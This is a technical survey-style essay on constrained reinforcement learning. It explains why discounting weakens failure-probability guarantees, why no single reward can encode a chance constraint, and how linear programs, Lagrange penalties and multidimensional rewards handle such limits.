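If every run ends after a known number of steps, the designer can ignore long-run behavior. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train walking robots and drones. They replace the limit on the probability of failure with a limit on a sum of costs, and work out how much discounting weakens the guarantee.

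Number the steps of a run from 0 to $T$, and let $U_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The cost at each step is

$$c_t = U_t - \frac{\delta}{T+1}.$$

A safe step thus earns a small credit, and the credits of a whole run add up to the permitted failure probability $\delta$. The constraint is that the expected discounted sum of costs must not exceed zero, or equivalently

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t U_t\right] \le \frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t.$$

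Three inequalities lead from here to the failure probability:

$$\Pr(\text{some } U_t = 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} U_t\right] \;\le\; \gamma^{-T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t U_t\right] \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t-T}.$$

The first is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The second holds because no step has a discount weight below $\gamma^T$, so dividing by $\gamma^T$ restores at least what discounting took away. The third is the constraint itself. The right-hand side equals $\delta\,\kappa(\gamma)$, where

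$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

With no discounting, $\kappa = 1$ and the policy meets the limit $\delta$. With discounting, $\kappa$ is above 1, and the failure probability can exceed the limit by up to

$$\delta\,(\kappa(\gamma)-1) \;\le\; \frac{\delta\,T(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma^{T}}.$$

For a fixed horizon, this excess is of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, so it disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But the $\gamma^T$ in the denominator makes it grow very fast once $T$ is much larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a 5% limit and $T = 100$, the guarantee weakens to 5.3% at $\gamma = 0.999$ and to 8.6% at $\gamma = 0.99$. A ten-second episode of the humanoid robot in the paper's experiments has 500 decisions. With $T = 500$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. This is not only because the proof is loose. A robot that stayed safe until the last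 step and then fell in every run would satisfy the constraint, because its fall would count as only 0.0066, while the permitted total is 0.0099.

Mestres and colleagues give an exact correction: divide the credit by $\kappa$. For $T = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this means designing for a failure probability of 2.9% to guarantee one of at most 5%. The correction has to cover the worst case, in which failures come at the end. As a result, a policy whose failures come at the first step and last only one step is limited to failing in about 1.8% of runs.

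Even without discounting, meeting the limit on the sum is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the probability limit, because the union bound counts a run once for every unsafe step. The robot from the first section enters an unsafe area in only 1% of its runs, but it takes ten steps to leave, so it breaks a 5% limit on the sum. Counting only the first entry in each run removes the difference at $\gamma = 1$.

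Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the stricter summed limit also lowers the best achievable task reward. People use it anyway because it is easier to learn from. The exact probability depends on a single yes-or-no outcome at the end of each run, so estimates of how each action affects it are very noisy. As a compromise, Chen and Paternain propose giving a score of 1 to each stretch of consecutive steps that is safe throughout. Stretches of one step give the summed limit, and a stretch as long as the run gives the exact probability. With a suitable threshold, every length in between also guarantees the original limit.

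Mestres and colleagues had the same trouble. Learning tended to stall when they used the exact probability. In practice, a discount factor below 1 worked better, along with a smoothed cost that rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region. They knowingly accepted the resulting loss of guarantee.

### Discounting the task but not the failures

A natural compromise is to discount the task reward, so that the robot hurries, but not the failure probability. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) take this approach in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* for systems such as self-driving cars, because they argue that the probability of a hazard must not be discounted even if other rewards are. However, one ordinary reward can then no longer express both parts, even if the designer is happy to trade them off at a fixed weight.

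Suppose the parcel robot comes across a shortcut once in each run, at an unpredictable step $t$. Taking it gives a reward of 1 and carries a 0.001 risk of failure. Nothing else gives a reward. The task reward has a discount factor of 0.99, while the penalty for failure is 500 at any step. Valued from the start of the run, the shortcut's reward is $0.99^t$ and its expected penalty is 0.5. The robot should therefore take the shortcut up to step 68 and refuse it from step 69 onwards, although the immediate reward and the risk are the same at every step. No stationary policy does this. If the same discount factor applied to both the reward and the penalty, they would shrink together and the robot's choice would not depend on $t$. If the robot replanned on reaching the shortcut and counted time from that moment, it would take the shortcut at any step.

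Pitis (2023) gives a more familiar example of such a reversal in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Each day an agent either plays, which earns 0.5 discounted by a factor of 0.5 per day, or works, which earns 0.3 discounted by a factor of 0.9 per day. Always playing is worth 1.00 and always working is worth 3.00. Playing today and working ever after is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. The best plan is therefore to put off work for exactly one day. But the agent faces the same choice the next day and puts off work again, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four outcomes.

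Pitis proves that this is unavoidable. Suppose that each objective, and the combination of them, ranks uncertain prospects by expected value, and that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every state. Suppose also that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with tomorrow's. Then every value, including the combined one, equals an immediate reward plus a discounted future value. Putting the two facts together gives

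$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma_\Sigma, \qquad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma_\Sigma,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ the discount factors of the two objectives, and $\gamma_\Sigma$ that of the combination. If both weights differ from zero, the discount factors must be equal. A task discounted at 0.99 and a failure probability discounted at 1 are not. Letting the combined discount factor vary with the state and action doesn't help, since the theorem covers that case, though a reward that depends on history can escape it.

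Feinberg and Shwartz worked out what good policies for mixed discounting look like in the 1990s. Their paper *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* covers maximising a sum of discounted rewards with different discount factors, all below 1. When there are finitely many states and actions, some problems have no stationary policy that is close to optimal, randomised or not. But all of them have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and time step, and from some step onwards only on the state. By then the more heavily discounted rewards are worth so little that the other rewards take priority. The robot with the shortcut likewise puts safety first late in a run and uses the task only to break ties.

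*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* extends this to explicit limits and shows that the policy needs no more extra actions for randomising than there are limits. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives a practical algorithm for minimising one discounted cost with a limit on another. If the policy is not allowed to randomise, it can need infinite memory to reach given values of several discounted objectives, even in an environment without chance, as Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak (2013) show in *Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs*.

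A failure probability has a discount factor of 1, so the case where all factors are below 1 doesn't cover it. The equivalence with average rewards places it among the mixtures of discounted and average reward that *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* studies. Such mixtures may have no optimal policy. Suppose a robot earns a discounted reward for every step it waits and an undiscounted bonus if it ever reaches the depot. Leaving one step later is always better, but never leaving forfeits the bonus, so there is no best time to leave. Avoiding failure doesn't create this problem, because postponing a failure forever prevents it.

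Combining a discounted reward with an undiscounted requirement also makes computation harder. With one discount factor, a planner can use the occupancy measure, which is the expected number of (discounted) visits to each state-action pair. The return and any limits are weighted sums of these numbers, so a linear program can find the best policy. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) combines a discounted reward with a requirement that the robot satisfy a temporal-logic rule with probability 1. This requires two occupancy measures, one discounted and one not. Both must come from the same policy, so they must agree on how often the robot chooses each action when it is in a given state. Because this is a condition on ratios rather than sums, the paper adds yes-or-no variables to enforce it. These turn the linear program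 into a mixed-integer one, which can take exponentially long to solve.

Simple learning methods can also fail to settle on a policy. In a small example by Lee and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of −1 per step and must keep its probability of failure at or below 0.85. It has a choice in only one place, where always going left leads to failure with probability 0.89 and always going right with probability 0.59. An agent that currently goes right estimates the risk of going left once, and right from then on, at 0.82. Going left therefore seems to be within the limit, and it ends the run sooner, so the agent switches to left. It then finds that its risk is 0.89 and switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Lee and colleagues attribute this to combining a deterministic policy with a limit that must hold in every state, so discounting the failures would not reliably prevent it. Their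 algorithm instead carries constraints over from earlier rounds of learning, so that the agent doesn't keep returning to an action it has already found to be unsafe.

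## Why can no single reward hold the probability of failure at a chosen limit?

If every run ends, the designer can avoid discounting and count each reward and each failure in full, however late it comes. Even then, in most environments no single reward can hold the probability of failure to a limit of 5%. Any reward that makes the best permitted behaviour optimal also makes some forbidden behaviour optimal. The three routes are enough to show this, and the general proof follows the same steps.

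### A coin toss beats the medium route

The medium route, with a task reward of 7 and a failure probability of 0.04, is the robot's best choice only if it must use the same route every time. Suppose instead that it tosses a fair coin before each run and takes the fast route on heads and the slow route on tails. Its expected task reward is $(10+6)/2 = 8$ and its failure probability is $(0.10+0)/2 = 0.05$. This meets the limit exactly and earns 1 more than the medium route.

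No other mixture does better. A mixture of the fast and slow routes with failure probability $p$ earns $6 + 40p$. The medium route fails with probability 0.04 and earns less than the 7.6 this formula gives. So any mixture of the three routes with failure probability $p$ earns at most $6 + 40p$, which is 8 at the limit.

Even if the designer can choose any reward, not just the task reward with a penalty for failure, only three numbers matter in this problem: the expected rewards $v_F$, $v_M$ and $v_S$ of the fast, medium and slow routes. The coin toss has expected reward $(v_F + v_S)/2$. If the coin toss is optimal, neither $v_F$ nor $v_S$ can exceed this average, so both must equal it. Always taking the fast route is therefore also optimal, and it fails in 10% of runs.

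### Policies as points

To extend the argument to longer runs, we need to describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected number of visits $x(s,a)$ to each state-action pair, here without discounting. Assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every run ends under every policy, so that these numbers are finite. Let $r(s,a)$ be the task reward, and let $f(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads straight to a failure state, where the run ends. Then

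$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad p(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,f(s,a).$$

The formula for $p(\pi)$ works because a run fails at most once, so the expected number of failures equals the probability of failure. Suppose the robot is stuck in mud, and each attempt frees it with probability 0.18, tips it over with probability 0.02 and otherwise changes nothing. It makes five attempts on average, so its failure probability is $5 \times 0.02 = 0.10$.

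Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. The numbers must be non-negative, and in every state where the run continues, departures must balance arrivals:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a').$$

The left-hand side is the expected number of times the robot acts in $s$. The right-hand side is the probability $\mu(s)$ of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals from elsewhere. Any numbers that pass both tests are the expected counts for some policy, which chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

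*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) uses equations of this kind for requirements such as "reach state 1 with probability at least 0.6 and state 2 with probability at least 0.3". It proves that if any policy meets such requirements, even one that remembers the whole run, some stationary policy, possibly a randomised one, also meets them. When every run ends either in failure or at a safe end, "fail in at most 5% of runs" means the same as "reach a safe end in at least 95% of runs", so the result covers that limit on failure. It does not cover the example by Omidi and colleagues in which the agent can wait forever, because some of those runs never end.

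The balance equations and the non-negativity conditions are all linear, so the occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. For the parcel robot, it is a triangle with one route at each corner. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that, for discounted visits, every occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. For undiscounted runs that finish in an end state, *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) proves that every corner comes from a deterministic stationary policy, even when there are infinitely many states and actions.

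### Why a forbidden policy ties for best

Any reward that depends on the state and action is a linear function on this polytope, so its optimal policies form a face. A face is the part of a polytope that touches a flat surface resting against it from outside. It can be a corner, an edge, a whole side or, if the reward gives every policy the same value, the entire polytope. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) equivalently describes the optimal policies as all the mixtures of the optimal deterministic ones.

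Let $x^*$ be the best permitted point, and suppose it lies on an edge between the corners $u$ and $v$, so that $x^* = (1-t)u + tv$ with $t$ strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that $u$ has a failure probability below $\delta$ and $v$ has one above it. Take any reward $r$ that makes $x^*$ optimal, and call the optimal value $M$. Write $r \cdot u$ for the value of $u$ under this reward. Because values are linear,

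$$(1-t)\,(r \cdot u) + t\,(r \cdot v) = M.$$

Neither $r \cdot u$ nor $r \cdot v$ can exceed the maximum $M$, so both equal $M$. The deterministic policy at $v$ is therefore also optimal, and its probability of failure exceeds the limit.

The best permitted point usually lies partway along an edge. The limit makes a flat cut through the polytope and removes everything on the far side. If the best policy for the task is on the far side, the best permitted point must lie on the cut, because from any point short of it, a small step towards the best policy would raise the task reward and still meet the limit. The task reward is linear, so some corner of the remaining piece is always optimal. A corner on the cut is either where the cut crosses an edge or an original corner that the cut passes through. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the cut passes through an original corner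 for only finitely many values of $\delta$.

The problem remains even if several permitted policies tie for best. Suppose no deterministic policy has a failure probability of exactly $\delta$. Each of the best permitted policies has a failure probability of exactly $\delta$ and is a mixture of deterministic policies whose failure probabilities average to $\delta$. Since none of those probabilities equals $\delta$, at least one is above it. A reward that makes the mixture optimal also makes every policy in it optimal, including any whose failure probability is above $\delta$.

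A shorter argument proves part of this result. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so if the best permitted behaviour has to randomise, it can't be any reward's only optimum. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* uses this fact in its proof about corners. But the shorter argument doesn't rule out that the policies tied with the best permitted one are merely too cautious. The argument about edges shows that at least one of them is too dangerous.

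### Limits that a reward can express

A single reward is enough if the limit is slack, meaning that the best policy for the task already meets it. With a limit of 12%, the parcel robot can maximise its task reward and take the fast route. If several policies tie for best at the task and only some meet the limit, a small penalty for failure rules out the others.

If even the safest policy exceeds the limit, no policy is acceptable, so there is nothing to encode. If the limit equals the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve, the cut meets the polytope only at its boundary, and the permitted policies form a face. A large enough penalty for failure then makes the best of them optimal. In the three-route example, this happens when the limit is zero.

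In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) similarly prove that a deterministic policy is good enough when the permitted probability of leaving the safe region is zero. They also remark that, with finitely or countably many states and actions, the best policy under a limit on expected cost is "always stochastic". This is too strong, because the best policy need not randomise when the limit is slack.

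A reward can also work if the cut passes exactly through the right corner. If the medium route has a task reward of 8 instead of 7, a moderate penalty can make it optimal, and it is the best permitted behaviour under a limit of 4%. But under the original limit of 5%, the robot should take the fast route one time in six and the medium route otherwise, for an average task reward of 8.33, and no reward makes that mixture the only optimal behaviour.

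The corner also has to be the best permitted point. With the original reward of 7, a limit of 4% still passes through the medium route's corner, but the robot can earn 7.6 at the same risk by taking the fast route in 40% of runs and the slow route in the rest.

Etessami and colleagues give an example in which a compromise is good enough to maximize a single reward. One action reaches the first of two targets with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. Another reaches the second with probability 0.8 and never reaches the first. A third reaches each with probability 0.5. With a reward of 1 for each target reached, the expected rewards are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so the third action is best. The medium route is also a compromise, but it is worse than tossing a coin between the extremes.

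### The limit as a linear program

If the designer can state the limit separately, the problem is not hard to solve. It becomes a constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In terms of occupancy measures, the task is to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,f(s,a) \le \delta,$$

where $x$ must also be non-negative and satisfy the balance equations. Everything here is linear in $x$, so this is a linear program. For the parcel robot, the unknowns are the probabilities of the three routes:

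$$\text{maximise } 10x_F + 7x_M + 6x_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.10x_F + 0.04x_M \le 0.05, \quad x_F + x_M + x_S = 1.$$

The solution is $x_F = x_S = 0.5$ and $x_M = 0$, which is the coin toss.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári uses Altman's book to make the same contrast in the discounted case. A constrained MDP can be written as a linear program, but not as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. He concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" when a problem has such constraints.

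His example with two states, in which moving right gains on the main signal but loses on the constrained one, also shows how much randomising can increase the average reward. Suppose 51% of runs start on the left. The best permitted policy stays there about 4% of the time and has an average reward of 0.98. Always moving would earn 1, but it breaks the constraint. The only permitted deterministic policy is always to stay, which earns 0.49, the lowest of any policy. Banning randomisation therefore loses almost the entire difference in reward between the best policy and the worst.

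However, with one limit, the robot needs to randomise in at most one state, and only between two actions. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than constraints. The constraints here are one balance equation per state, plus the limit. Each state the robot visits needs at least one action with a positive count, so at most one state can have a second such action.

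With $K$ limits, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most $K$ states. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves this for long-run average rewards. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the result to discounted problems with infinitely many states, where an optimal policy needs at most $K$ more actions than a policy that doesn't randomise.

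The robot can also randomise only once, by picking a deterministic policy at random before it sets off and following it for the whole run. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, a mixture of at most $J+1$ deterministic policies is enough for $J$ limits on non-negative costs, so a single limit on failure requires at most two. Altman's article *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* includes a linear program that computes the best such mixture.

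A limit that applies from every state, however, amounts to a separate limit for each state. Shen and colleagues study a version in which, whenever the robot is in the safe region, its probability of staying there for the next $T$ steps must be high enough. They show that one of the best policies chooses randomly between two actions in each state, and both the actions and their probabilities can vary from state to state.

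They also study an average over starting states, and show that tossing a coin between two deterministic policies is better than using any single deterministic policy when the best reward without randomising is a strictly convex function of the permitted risk. Each extra point of risk then adds more reward than the one before. The three routes are similar, because extra risk adds more reward between medium and fast than between slow and medium.

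### Why the right price for failure is not enough

There is a tempting way to get rid of the limit. The designer introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, a price for each unit of failure probability, and maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(p(\pi) - \delta\bigr).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is the task reward with a penalty of $\lambda$ for failure, plus a constant $\lambda\delta$ that doesn't affect which policy is best. For the parcel robot, the values are as follows.

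| Price $\lambda$ | Fast | Medium | Slow | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 9 | 7.2 | 7 | 9 |
| 40 | 8 | 7.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 | 7 | 7.6 | 9 | 9 |
| 80 | 6 | 7.8 | 10 | 10 |

The highest value in each row is an upper bound on the task reward of any permitted policy, because a permitted policy has $p(\pi) \le \delta$ and so its value in $L$ is at least its task reward. The lowest of these bounds is 8, when the penalty is 40, and the coin toss earns exactly 8. When the lowest upper bound equals the best permitted reward, the duality gap is zero.

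*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for a general class of policies. It describes the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent, in the sense that they give the same trade-off curve. This might suggest that the designer only has to find the penalty of 40 and train an ordinary learning algorithm on the penalised reward.

But 40 is the penalty at which the fast route, the slow route and all their mixtures tie. An algorithm that returns the fast route has solved the penalised problem correctly, even though that route breaks the limit. Szepesvári calls the mistake of assuming that such a solution must respect the limit "the scalarization fallacy". The best permitted policy does maximise $L$ at the right penalty, but other policies may maximise it too.

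He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses at random with equal probabilities, every strategy has the same expected winnings. A player could choose rock every time and lose nothing on average, until the opponent noticed and switched to paper. Only choosing at random in the same way prevents the opponent from exploiting the player's strategy. Similarly, the coin toss is the only one of the tied mixtures that both meets the limit and uses all of the permitted risk. A penalty for failure that responded to the robot's behaviour would rise whenever the robot failed too often and fall whenever it was too cautious, but a fixed reward can't adjust the penalty.

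*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which knowing the right weights on the constraints provides no information about the right policy. An agent moves between a base and two regions it must monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it may stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can achieve this by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability in every state, which splits its time equally among the three places.

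Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in the first region and $\lambda_2$ for each step in the second. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is the most it can. If the larger of them is above 1, the agent moves to the region with that reward and stays there. The only remaining case in which neither region is neglected is $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$. Every step then earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including one that never visits the second region.

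Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider only weighted sums of the three given signals, but no other reward for states and actions would work either. A deterministic policy always leaves the base for the same region, so it can't keep visiting both. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so every reward has an optimal policy that doesn't keep visiting both regions.

The zero gap assumes that the agent may randomise and that the transition probabilities are known. If the parcel robot must commit to one route, its best permitted reward is 7 but the lowest upper bound is still 8, a gap of 1. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is above zero when the transition probabilities are known only to within a range, and disappears when that range shrinks to a single value.

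How much the tie matters in practice depends on how far apart the tied policies are. A designer who sets the price slightly too high gets the safer end of the edge, $u$, and gives up a task reward of

$$\lambda\,\bigl(\delta - p(u)\bigr).$$

For the parcel robot this is $40 \times 0.05 = 2$, a quarter of the best permitted reward. If the safer end failed in 4.9% of runs and the penalty for failure were the same, the loss would be only 0.04. Large environments can have many more corners. Etessami and colleagues construct a family of MDPs in which the number of corners on the trade-off curve grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. So the loss may be small in a large environment, but the designer still has to find the right penalty, because one that is slightly too low gives the end of the edge that breaks the limit.

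### If the robot may not toss a coin

The coin toss arguably exploits the wording of the limit. The average risk is within the limit, but once the coin has landed, the robot takes either a route with no risk or the fast route, where anyone working nearby faces twice the permitted risk. Szepesvári expects people to be reluctant to accept randomisation in applications such as autonomous driving, because it makes a system harder to explain and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the system's decisions reproducible, but would not solve the problems of explanation and accountability.

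If the designer rules out randomising, the medium route is again the best permitted choice. It is a corner of the triangle, so some reward makes it the only optimum, such as 1 for taking the medium route and 0 for taking either of the others. The designer can encode any deterministic policy in a similar way, by giving 0 whenever the robot takes the policy's action and −1 whenever it does anything else. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the best permitted policy. The robot is then rewarded only for copying that policy, and neither the 5% limit nor the task reward appears in the new reward.

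Finding that answer can also be very hard. If the only requirement is a limit on failure, the designer can easily check whether some deterministic policy meets it by computing the safest policy and its failure probability. But checking whether some deterministic policy meets two requirements at once, such as a limit on failure and a minimum task reward, is NP-hard. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is also NP-hard.

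The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Szepesvári's version has a discount factor of 1/2, but it can be adapted to a failure probability. Suppose the robot starts at the depot of a site with $N$ locations joined by one-way roads. A deterministic policy picks one road out of each location. The robot earns 1 each time it is at the depot. At every location, including the depot at the start, the run ends with probability 1/2, and it counts as a failure if it ends at the depot. A policy that visits every location once before returning to the depot has

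$$J = \frac{1}{1-2^{-N}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-2^{-N}}.$$

Suppose the robot must earn a task reward of at least this $J$ with a failure probability of at most this $p$. A robot that returns to the depot after fewer than $N$ steps is there too often and exceeds the failure limit. A robot that never returns earns only 1, which is too little. A deterministic policy therefore meets both requirements only if it makes a full round trip, so a fast method for checking whether such a policy exists would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. If the robot may randomise, the same check is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

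## Does the answer change with what it means for a reward to encode a task?

The answer changes considerably. A reward can encode any single deterministic policy, including always taking the medium route. It can encode the set of policies that meet a 5% limit only in a loose sense, where the reward does not include the 5% figure. It cannot rank policies in the order that the limit and the task together require.

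### One wanted policy

A designer who already knows which deterministic policy they want can make it optimal by rewarding its actions, as with the medium route earlier. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call the problem of encoding a task "rather trivial" if it only means making that policy optimal.

An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows exactly which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. The designer lists one or more permitted actions in each state, and the set consists of all policies that choose only permitted actions, with any probabilities. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes this set optimal, and no reward can produce any other kind of set.

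A reward that encodes only one policy also doesn't keep a robot within the failure limit while it is still learning. Suppose the robot currently takes the medium route in 80% of runs. Under a reward of 1 for the medium route and 0 for the other two, it scores 0.8 whichever route it takes in the remaining runs. But it fails in 3.2% of all runs if that route is the slow one, and in 5.2%, which breaks the limit, if it is the fast one.

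### A set of acceptable policies

In the strict version of this sense, Abel and colleagues require Alice's acceptable policies to tie for the highest value. In the looser version, each acceptable policy only needs a higher value than every unacceptable one. No reward can encode certain sets of acceptable policies, for two different reasons.

One reason is that if two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, they have the same value from the start state, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other not.

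The other reason matters more. Suppose an agent alternates between two states and can choose action 1 or action 2 in each. Alice wants it to use each action in exactly one state. Write $V_{12}$ for the value of choosing action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Each value is the sum of a part earned in the first state and a part earned in the second, so

$$V_{11} + V_{22} = V_{12} + V_{21}.$$

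If both acceptable policies have the highest value $M$, the values of the two unacceptable ones add up to $2M$. Neither can exceed $M$, so both equal $M$ and are also optimal. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails in a similar way. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which treats reward as a language for stating preferences, uses the looser version when it reports this result. The equation rules out that version too, because the two unacceptable policies cannot both have lower values than the two acceptable ones and still have the same total.

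A reward function can sometimes encode a probability limit under the looser version but not the strict one. Suppose the parcel robot passes two forks, and at each it can take a safe road or a shortcut on which it fails with probability 0.04. Taking one shortcut gives a failure probability of 4%, but taking both gives $1 - 0.96^2$, or about 7.8%. Under a 5% limit, three of the four deterministic policies are acceptable. For all three to be optimal, the two roads must be equally good at each fork, but then taking both shortcuts is also optimal. Abel and colleagues use the same pattern of three acceptable policies out of four to show that the two versions differ.

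In the looser version, an undiscounted reward of −1 for failure and 0 for everything else is enough, because every policy within the limit scores higher than every policy beyond it. But the same reward also encodes a limit of 1% or 50%. Alice applies the limit by choosing a cutoff score, which Bob never sees. He maximises the reward, so he takes the safe road at both forks, however much time that takes.

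Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies. If the robot may randomise, no reward can satisfy the strict version, even in the three-route example. A robot that takes the fast route in 1% of runs and the slow route otherwise is acceptable, because it fails in 0.1% of runs. But a reward can make this policy optimal only if both routes are optimal, and then always taking the fast route is also optimal, even though it is unacceptable.

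The same thing happens in any environment where one policy's failure probability is below $\delta$ and another's is above it. Mixing a small enough share of the second policy into the first gives a policy that meets the limit. If that mixture is optimal, both policies are too, as the argument about edges showed. The policies with failure probability at most $\delta$ are therefore exactly the optimal policies for some reward in only two cases. Either $\delta$ is the lowest probability any policy can attain, and a reward of −1 for failure works, or every policy meets the limit, and a reward of zero everywhere works.

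### A test for whether a reward exists

An algorithm by Abel and colleagues takes a known environment and a list of acceptable deterministic policies, and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It first computes the expected discounted visits of each acceptable policy and each "fringe" policy, which is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. A linear program then looks for a reward under which the acceptable policies tie and every fringe policy scores lower by at least a margin $\epsilon$. The program maximizes $\epsilon$, and if the maximum is not above zero, no reward works.

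The program can ignore policies beyond the fringe. From any such policy, the agent can reach an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, raising the value with each change. That optimal policy is on Alice's list, so the path must pass through a fringe policy. The starting policy is therefore worth less than that fringe policy, which is worth less than every acceptable one.

The running time is polynomial in the length of Alice's list, but the list can be long. A robot that passes 20 forks with two roads each has more than a million deterministic policies, and a probability limit could allow a large share of them. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the reward may take only finitely many values.

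Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could encode. Rewards could encode more of the sets under the looser definition than under the strict one, and fewer as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, results on random sets are weak evidence about the tasks people want done.

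A second experiment used the textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, and gave each move a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. With the reward that the algorithm designed, a standard learning method quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, which favours different behaviour near the fire, the policies it settled on matched the acceptable ones slightly less well on average over 50 runs.

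### Signals with a threshold

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies the case where the designer can use several reward signals and set a lower bound on the value of each. A policy is feasible if its value on every signal meets that signal's bound. The signals encode Alice's set of acceptable policies if every acceptable policy is feasible and no unacceptable one is.

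Two reward signals are enough to encode the task of using each action in exactly one state. Suppose action 2 gives 1 on the first signal and −1 on the second, action 1 gives 0 on both, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent's discounted return must be at least 2 on the first signal and at least −8 on the second. An agent that uses action 2 in one state gets about 5 and −5, which meets both minimums. An agent that never uses action 2 gets 0 on the first signal, and one that always uses it gets −10 on the second, so each misses a minimum.

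Miura also gives the general conditions. Some number of signals is enough exactly when no unacceptable policy's visit counts are a weighted average of the acceptable policies' counts. The designer can then exclude each unacceptable policy with its own flat boundary. One signal is enough exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable policies' counts equals a weighted average of the unacceptable policies' counts. Deterministic policies are at the corners of the polytope, and a corner is never an average of other points. Constraints can therefore separate any set of deterministic policies from the rest, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical visit counts.

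*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites Miura for the claim that multidimensional rewards can express strictly more than scalar ones. For a probability limit, however, the advantage comes from requiring the agent to reach a bound instead of a maximum, not from the extra dimension. A single signal of −1 for failure, with a lower bound of −0.05, separates the policies that meet a 5% limit from all the others, including randomised ones. The designer needs a second signal only to get the parcels delivered, a part of the problem that Miura leaves out.

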